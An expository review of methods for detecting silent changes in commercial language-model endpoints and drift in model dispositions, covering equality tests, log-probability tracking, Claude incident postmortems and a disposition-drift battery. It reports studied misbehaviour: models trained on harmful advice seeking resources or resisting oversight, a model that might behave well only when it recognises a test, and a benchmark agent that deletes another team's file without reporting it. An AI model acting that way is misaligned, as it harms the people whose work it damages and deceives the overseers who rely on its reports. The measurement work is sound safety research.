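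These figures come from a revised version of the study; the first version tested only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behavior had changed but found no evidence that it had lost an ability. They argue that a model gets its abilities from its long, expensive initial training, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change its behavior from one month to the next.

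The revised study adds composite numbers, and its results support much of this criticism. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on the primes but rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on the composites. Overall accuracy still fell from its initial 84%, but reaching that score doesn't require any real test for primes. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the range used are even or end in 5, so calling those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%.

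The code results have a similar explanation. The June model added formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A company that fed the output straight into other software would have seen failures, even though the code was correct more often.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often two runs of the same model version gave different answers, which provides a baseline for judging change between versions. On an opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, while 27% of answers changed between the March and June versions.

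### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a formal statistical test. The tester compares the endpoint with a trusted reference, which can be the weights that a developer has published or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test has three steps:

1. *Sample answers.* The tester sends the same prompts to both, about ten times each. In the main experiments, the models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens.
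2. *Measure the distance.* For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token. It averages these matches within the reference set, within the endpoint set and between the two sets. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
3. *Compare with chance.* The program pools the answers, shuffles them, deals them into two new sets and measures the distance again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a distance at least as large as the real one. If the reference is cheap to run, the tester can instead draw both sets from it repeatedly.

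Suppose two reference answers match at 24% of positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 28%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 20%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles gave a distance of 0.12 or more, the p-value would be 0.003, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

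Counting matches by position is crude because one extra word shifts everything after it. It still worked better than looking for identical answers, which are rare in samples this small.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. With ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression to lower precision and watermarking, which adds a statistical pattern to a model's word choice so that its text can be recognised later. Power was much lower when the weights went only from 32 to 16 bits. The test also had a more than 50% chance of detecting 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester does not always need to guess which subject an update affects.

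In the summer of 2024, the team audited 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve four of Meta's Llama models. Many users accept 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Running a set of prompts on an endpoint cost at most $0.93.

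A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI disclosed that it used compression, yet all its endpoints passed. The audited endpoints may have been uncompressed, or the test may have missed the difference. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, that Liang co-founded Together AI, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Log probability tracking

A single audit is cheap, but the cost adds up with frequent monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated that hourly sampling for Model Equality Testing would cost $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method. Their method relies on the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which some endpoints can return along with the token the model chose.

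Log probabilities provide more information than text because each token in the text is only one draw from the model's probabilities. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a word from 60% to 58%. A tester who sees only the text would need about 9,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. With log probabilities, every answer would show it as a move from −0.51 to −0.54.

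Log probabilities vary even when nobody has changed the model, because rounding differs between chips and between batches of users' requests. The method therefore treats each reading as a sample. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, about ten times in each period. A program averages each candidate token's log probability within each period, takes the absolute difference between the two periods, and averages those differences across tokens. For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the second, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the result is 0.2. Shuffling the readings between the periods shows how often ordinary variation would produce a difference that large.

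The researchers built the TinyChange benchmark to find the smallest change a test can detect. It contains 58 altered copies of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between about 0.1% and 100% of their weights removed.

The table compares the new method with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 algebra questions. The ranking score measures how well each method separates altered copies of a model from unaltered ones. The next column gives the smallest loss of weights that each method detected well.

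| Method | Prompts | Ranking score (95% interval) | Weights removed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 50% | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 0.1% | $0.14 |

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its overall lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the two intervals overlap, so its clearest advantage is its lower cost. The 14 cents pay for one request an hour, so a comparison based on ten new readings takes ten hours.

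All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added numbers. In the smallest Qwen model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, hourly tests would raise about one false alarm a day on every unchanged endpoint. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with published weights.

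None of the providers contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are therefore well-founded suspicions, and the number of false alarms among them is unknown.

Access is the main limitation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the method by refusing requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

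### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for log probabilities by using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first output. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts, tiny variations in the calculation decide which of the two appears. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. The test is sensitive because it relies on near-ties, which made a model look fragile in Jeong's damage tests.

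The tester finds such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. Five prompts with three answers each gave a ranking score of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange, for $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

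Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested their monitoring system by changing a model while the system ran. At the next hourly check, it flagged a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compression to 8 bits. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, the system flagged a commercial endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

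A related test checks whether a reseller, which passes requests on to other companies, has secretly substituted a cheaper model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number at random, because models differ in which answers they give most often. They compare 250 answers with a stored reference of 5,000. For four models examined in detail, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. But a reseller that served the right model with different settings could also fail the test.

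### Three faults in Claude

An incident in 2025 shows how hard changes can be to notice, even for the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. All three were in the systems that run the model:

- *Wrong servers.* From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
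- *Corrupted output.* A wrong setting introduced on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong. A few users who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
- *Dropped tokens.* New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. An earlier workaround had masked the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

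Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and began reversing the faulty changes on 2 September. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

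Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a rough illustration, suppose the model normally scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark and the wrong servers reduce that to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Even in the worst hour it falls by only 3.2 points, while the score's standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.8 points.

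The faults were also hard to diagnose because they produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the live system, where the routing fault occurred. It has since promised to do so, and to use evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

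An outside monitor would also have struggled to detect the problem. Ten independent requests sent in early August would have had about a 92% chance of all reaching the right servers.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, tracing complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one accidentally kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one told the model to keep its answers short. The endpoint that developers use directly was unaffected, so testing it would not have detected the changes. The company's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction to keep answers short had caused a 3% drop.

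### What a detected change does not show

A detected change does not show that the model got worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. In some cases, two versions were far apart on this measure although neither was more accurate, because both failed almost every problem, one with faulty code and the other with nonsense.

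More sensitive tests make this problem worse because they also detect harmless changes. A single step of fine-tuning, for example, may have no effect that a user would notice. The tests also do not identify the cause of a change, as the hardware change at Parasail shows. Identifying which tendencies have changed takes a different kind of instrument, such as the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

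To find out whether a model got worse, a tester needs questions with known answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing the number of right answers lost with the number gained. If the new version loses 60 right answers out of 1,000 questions and gains 40, its score falls by two percentage points. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 60 of those 100 changes would be losses only about 3% of the time. The same drop would look like noise if the tester compared the overall scores as if they came from separate sets of questions.

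This method detected a drop in accuracy of just 0.79% in a compressed model. It still measures quality only on the chosen questions, which matters because an update can affect users differently. For example, the code written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was better for people who copied it by hand but worse for people whose software ran it automatically.

### Deciding whether to accept an update

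*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes that each company building on a model define what it can tolerate, because the same change can help one user and harm another. The proposal has three parts. A *production contract* states what the model must do, with measurable limits. A *test suite* groups prompts by the kind of damage a failure would cause. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update or flags it for review if any group falls short.

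One example is an assistant that writes code for business software. It must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, follow the required data format every time and produce no security violations. Because each group of tests has its own limit, a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. If the model fails, the company can change its prompts or how it uses the output, or switch to a fallback model, and then test again.

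The gate works best when a provider offers the new version alongside the old one. After a silent change, the old version may no longer exist, so the company can't block the update. It can only adapt or switch models, and it has to notice the change first. Cheap monitoring could help it do so. Chauvin and colleagues suggest tracking log probabilities often and using the alerts to start a fuller investigation, which could be a run of the company's own test suite.

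The limits in the contract are harder to set than the example suggests. Even without an update, a model that passes 97% of database tests in the long run would miss the 95% requirement in about 18% of trials with 100 tests. A model that follows the format 99.5% of the time would also break the perfect-format rule in 39% of trials with 100 answers. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that strict limits may cause too many false alarms.

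In a small trial, they ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, repeating each prompt for a total of three to five runs. Authentication and database functions were mostly stable across models, while tasks requiring a strict data format varied more. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.

The researchers also report a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest that an unannounced change was responsible. But they could not control randomness through the web interface, and they saw other prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so this could equally be ordinary variation. Repeating the prompt many times on both days would have given them a baseline for telling the two apart.

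## An instrument for detecting changes in a model's dispositions

A test that detects any change in a model's output can show that the model was updated, but not whether the new version is more willing to help with a dangerous request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University published in October 2026, describes a test battery for detecting changes in a model's dispositions. Kaplan defines a disposition as a stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, or passing up chances to gain access and influence. Unlike Jeong's temperament profiles, which treat both ends of a scale as legitimate, Kaplan's battery treats one end as right and the other as wrong, so a shift can count as damage.

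The method is based on how a laboratory checks a scale. A technician weighs the same object twice to see how far the readings differ, weighs objects of known weight, and then states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

### The questions and the judge

The battery covers three dimensions:

- *Self-interest.* Does the model decline resources, access or independence beyond what its task needs? There are 30 questions, each in six wordings.
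- *Oversight acceptance.* Does it accept being stopped or modified, without claiming a right to refuse? Again there are 30 questions in six wordings.
- *Harmful requests.* Does it refuse clearly harmful requests? The 35 requests come from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and have one wording each.

Each version of a model answers all 395 prompts twice, for a total of 790 replies. An LLM judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, sorts each reply into one of a few categories. On self-interest, a reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as "aligned", the paper's word for the right answer. The score for each dimension is the share of aligned replies, and drift is the difference between two versions' scores in percentage points. A reply that changes from declining to hedging therefore lowers the score as much as one that changes from declining to seeking the resource.

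To check the judge, an AI assistant labelled 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels, and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. When a reply took a clear position, the judge agreed with these reviewers 96% of the time. It did worse on replies that misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of the model's.

Kaplan first tried the battery on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Testers can switch Qwen's step-by-step reasoning on or off, while Llama always answers directly. The paper describes the judge as coming from a different model family from both, but Meta made both the judge and Llama 3.1. A second judge from another company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the replies from 1 to 7, and its grades showed the same main changes in self-interest.

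### How much scores vary when nothing has changed

Both models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers varied from run to run. Kaplan measured this variation by comparing each version's two sets of replies, which could differ only through noise. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points.

A similar estimate of noise sets the alarm threshold for each comparison. A program draws 30 times at random from the 30 questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the drift. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. A drift counts as detected if the interval excludes zero. The program keeps the six wordings of each question together because they tend to get similar answers, so they are not independent evidence.

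For Qwen with reasoning on, the standard error of a self-interest comparison is about 1.1 points, so the threshold is 1.96 times that, or 2.2 points. A true drift of exactly 2.2 points would cross the threshold only half the time, since noise is as likely to lower the reading as to raise it. A drift must be 2.8 standard errors, or 3.2 points, to have an 80% chance of detection. Kaplan calls this size the minimum detectable drift, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

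The limit is higher for models whose answers vary more. On self-interest, it is 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off and 8 to 11 for Llama. On harmful requests, of which there are only 35, it is 11 to 23 points. A better judge would barely lower the limit, because the judge accounts for only 2% to 16% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest comes from the models' own randomness.

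When Kaplan compared each version with itself, the threshold gave false alarms in 2 of 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on oversight and none of 40 on harmful requests. The overall rate was 2.5%, below the expected 5%, but with only 120 comparisons the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Even at 5%, a company that tested an unchanged model every week on all three dimensions should expect about eight false alarms a year.

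The server also affects scores. The unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest on a later server than on the first, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.6 points, so an unchanged model crossed the threshold. Most of the difference disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. People who monitor a commercial endpoint usually can't choose the server, so they would need a higher threshold or a way to measure this variation.

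### Seeding drift with medical advice

Kaplan tested whether the battery detects real drift by inducing it in models through further training on 6,000 medical questions, some with correct answers and the rest with subtly harmful ones. Across the copies, the share of harmful answers rose in steps from 0% to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The baseline was the copy trained only on correct answers, because any further training can change a model's behaviour.

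The table shows drift from that baseline in percentage points. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned replies.

| Harmful share | Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest, Llama | Oversight, Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | −1.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | −2.8 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | −10.1 |
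| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | −17.2 |

Self-interest changed most. Acceptance of oversight changed clearly only when reasoning was off and at least 75% of the training answers were harmful. Refusals of harmful requests also fell. With reasoning on, Qwen refused 79% of these requests after training on correct answers and 62% after training on harmful answers.

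With reasoning on, the battery detected no drift in self-interest until the harmful share reached 90%. In a later experiment that cut Qwen's reasoning off after 4,096 tokens, it detected a drift of about 4 points at a 75% share. This is the smallest detected effect of harmful training on self-interest that Kaplan reports. The limit of 3.2 points is therefore calculated, and no seeded drift has directly confirmed it.

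The most striking case was the copy trained on 75% harmful answers. With reasoning on, it was indistinguishable from the baseline, but with reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower. The training had changed the model, and reasoning kept the change out of its answers. Even a little reasoning removed most of the drift. When Kaplan allowed only 256 tokens, usually too few for the model to finish, the drift shrank from 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced it from 23 points to about 15, though this result is less certain.

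In a rough check, fewer than 2% of the model's replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, which suggests that it was not hiding bad intentions behind good answers. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the developer's original safety training prevail. Kaplan suggests repeating the training with reasoning included, which would test the first explanation.

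The hidden change also showed up in Qwen's activations. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the measure associated with power-seeking moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. But training on correct advice alone moved it too, by about twice as much as the harmful answers added, without making the model's behaviour less aligned. The measure can therefore detect a change in a model, but not whether the change is for the worse.

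Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model that passes with reasoning on may behave worse once deployed. Kaplan recommends testing both ways. The main experiments may also have missed some drift because they discarded unfinished replies. When Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, the program retried, and the longest attempts seemed to show more drift.

### Why an overall score missed the change

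Before settling on three dimensions, Kaplan tried seven, including whether a model keeps a correct answer under pushback and whether it reports its own errors. In this preliminary run, Qwen answered 47 questions with reasoning on. After fully harmful training, its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score for oversight acceptance by about 16. But its score across all seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), which the usual rule counts as no drift because the interval includes zero.

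If the seven dimensions count equally, an 18-point fall in one of them lowers the average by only 2.6 points, and the two falls together lower it by 4.9. The width of the interval implies that the smallest detectable drift in the average is about 7.6 points, so the run would probably not have detected either decrease. A larger battery could detect a small fall in the average but would not show which dimensions had fallen.

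Testing each dimension separately makes false alarms more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 30%. Picking the dimensions that moved most also exaggerates the effect, since some of them will have moved partly by luck. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two dimensions and tested them again. Self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18. Oversight fell by less than 3, which was not a reliable change. The preliminary run's drop in self-interest therefore appeared again with reasoning on, but its large drop in oversight did not.

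### What a negative result rules out

A tester who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed. In the simplest case, a model refuses all of 300 independent harmful requests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

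The calculation assumes the trials are independent. In Kaplan's data, answers to different wordings of a question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, 300 replies give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the model could still fail about 3% of the time.

For drift, Kaplan finds the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, which matches separate 5% tests for a rise and a fall. For Qwen with reasoning on and a 75% harmful share, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points in either direction. With reasoning off and a 25% share, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, giving a bound of 9.2 points. Neither comparison raised an alarm, but only the first rules out a drift of 5 points.

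Even that bound is optimistic, because the two copies ran on different servers, which can add a difference of up to about 3 points. It also applies only to the setting Kaplan tested, because the drift was 30 points with reasoning off.

Bounds matter most where failures are rare. Studies of fine-tuned open models often report misalignment in fewer than 1% of replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version, yet one well-known evaluation uses only eight questions. Repeating them thousands of times would give a precise failure rate for those questions, but not for the model's behaviour in general.

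### From seeded drift to ordinary updates

Kaplan did not test commercial models or providers' updates. Ordinary drift may look different, because a provider usually changes many things at once and has no reason to train a model on thousands of harmful answers. Some evidence suggests that the results extend beyond medicine. Llama's share of aligned answers on self-interest was 41 points lower after training on risky financial advice than after training on prudent advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the difference was only 6 points, and it no longer counted as drift once Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.

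The training on correct medical advice is closer to what a company might do to adapt a model to its business, and it affected a different dimension. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points afterwards, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off, although neither model became detectably less aligned on self-interest. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons. For Llama, the second judge's average rating on harmful requests rose slightly after the same training, so the two scoring methods gave conflicting results. If the fall in refusals is real, testers cannot assume that the dimensions most sensitive to harmful training are also those ordinary training affects.

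All the main results come from chat questions, which may miss changes in how a model acts as an agent. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training on chat prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests while it continued to misbehave in agent tasks. The questions also look like they come from a test. Two judges rated how likely this was at 6 out of 7 on average. Answers to the more test-like questions did not drift less, but a model that deliberately behaved well during tests could still pass.

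An outsider also lacks a control like Kaplan's, because nobody outside the company can train a second copy of a commercial model without the questionable part of an update. Comparing the model before and after the update can show that refusals fell, but not which part of the update caused the fall.

The judge is another source of error, even if it makes the same mistakes before and after a change. Kaplan argues that such mistakes cancel, so the judge need not be more capable than the model it grades. But they cancel only partly, because a judge that misses a fixed share of bad answers also shrinks the difference between two versions. The judge recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so a true rise of 50 percentage points in such answers would appear as 38.5.

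The argument also assumes that the judge stays the same. Kaplan ran the judge, Llama 3.3, through Together AI's online service, so the model behind that name could change between tests. If the judge began to classify 3% of aligned replies as hedging, an unchanged Qwen would appear to drift by about 3 points, close to the smallest drift the battery can detect. A tester can guard against this by keeping every reply, as Kaplan recommends, and having the current judge score the old and new replies together. The judge gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies it scored twice, which provides a baseline for detecting a change in the judge.

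### Comparing models with each other

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares different models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

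The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, it ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, according to Faisal, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

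These scores can help a company choose a model, but they don't show whether the model has changed since the test. The cheating rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 compare two products. If Anthropic altered Opus 5.5 without renaming it, the published 4.1% would describe the earlier version until someone repeated the test.

A repeat would also need an estimate of the noise. Faisal reports a cheating rate of 4.1% for Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If two runs had independent errors of that size, the rate would have to rise to about 11% for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing the two versions scenario by scenario, as Kaplan does with questions, could detect a smaller rise. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes them better suited to repeated use.

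## What would show that a test battery works

Kaplan tested the battery itself as well as the models, by measuring its noise and planting drift for it to find. Most of the other batteries come with results about models but little evidence about the tests. A battery should meet four demands, and an experiment can check each one:

- *It gives the same result when nothing has changed.* The tester runs it twice on the same model and varies only things that should not matter, such as the sample of questions, the judge or the random seed.
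- *It finds seeded faults.* Someone plants defects of different sizes in some copies of a model. A tester who doesn't know which copies are faulty then counts how many of them the battery flags, and how many sound copies it flags by mistake.
- *It measures the property it names.* The score moves when researchers change that property and stays put when they change others. A different test of the same property gives a similar result.
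- *It predicts failures in use.* The tester records scores before release and compares them with the failures that people later count in deployment.

### The same model, tested twice

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) of Google examined the stability of diagnostic tests. They trained ten copies of BERT, an early Google language model, five in each of two sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the training text. The researchers gave them three tests for social stereotypes. Two of these measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a counter-stereotyped one, so a neutral score is 50%.

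On CrowS-Pairs, the smaller copies averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. On its 105 examples about religion, they averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. On many individual examples, the five copies split three to two. Yet they scored almost the same as one another on ordinary language tasks, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on a sentiment benchmark.

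Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the models, since each of the five training runs produces a different one. The result shows that a diagnosis of one copy may not apply to another, and Aribandi and colleagues advise limiting conclusions to the copy tested. The third test, which compares the numbers a model uses to represent groups and attributes, gives clearer evidence that the test itself is faulty. The same copy often got a different result depending on whether the researchers used the numbers for the whole sentence or for the key words.

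Chance also affects each answer a newer model gives. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 runs of nine models on mathematics tests. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by more than three points.

Averaging over several runs reduces this noise, and a standard formula gives the number of runs needed. Let ρ be the reliability of a single run, meaning the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the systems. The average of n runs then has a reliability of

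nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this formula to find how many runs an agent test needs to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold. It needs four runs if ρ is 0.5 and 16 if ρ is 0.2. The five runs in the Princeton protocol are enough only if ρ is at least 0.44.

Reliability can also be high because the models being compared differ widely. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reached a reliability of 0.949 across 20 random draws of its questions, but such figures depend on how much the models differ. Suppose the noise in a test has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. If the true scores of successive versions of one model have a standard deviation of 2, it is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. A battery that ranks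 different models well may therefore be too noisy to detect a change between versions of one model.

Repeated runs reveal only part of the variation. Pan and colleagues note that agent rankings also depend on the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties, the running time, the judge and which questions are held back. They cite a framework by Vasundra Srinivasan for separating these influences. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks.

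For nine of the benchmarks, they estimated how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841, because a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. The reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(ts)),

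where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because models are good at different tasks, S the variance that arises because they suit different scaffolds, and R everything else.

Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(ts) but does not change S/s. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helps more, raising estimated reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

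These estimates are rough because each benchmark had results for only two or three scaffolds. They still suggest that the Princeton profile, with one scaffold per benchmark, is much better for comparing the agents it tested than for comparing the models inside them. Health checks have a further problem because they often compare a score with a fixed limit, and Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

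Human reviewers also add variation. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent had conducted for the recruitment firm micro1. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined in May, the agent's raw scores levelled off. Zhang and Esposito could correct for the difference because the reviewers' work overlapped, and the corrected score rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. Without that overlap, the researchers could not have told whether a change in scores came from the new reviewer or from the agent.

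### Finding planted faults

Kaplan's graded drift is one way to run this experiment. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a system that answers science questions. One version was sound, and the other three had a small, medium or large weakness in chemistry, mainly on advanced questions. The team compared several ways of choosing which answers to check, with 100 trials of each.

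An auditor who already knew where a system was weak could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers, but one who spread the checks evenly over subjects and levels often passed a faulty system. A program that used each result to predict where the next error was likely did better than the even spread, even without a list of subjects. A pass can therefore mean that the audit was weak, and the way to find out is to plant faults and see whether the audit detects them.

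This experiment covers only the faults someone thought to plant. Pan and colleagues note that most recent studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults built by the researchers. Researchers still need observations from real use to confirm the failure mechanisms in these studies before estimating failure rates from them.

### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate battery gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 2% of updates are faulty, and a battery catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 updates, 20 are faulty, and the battery flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound updates. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. A pass is more trustworthy, since only 2 of the 933 updates that pass are faulty.

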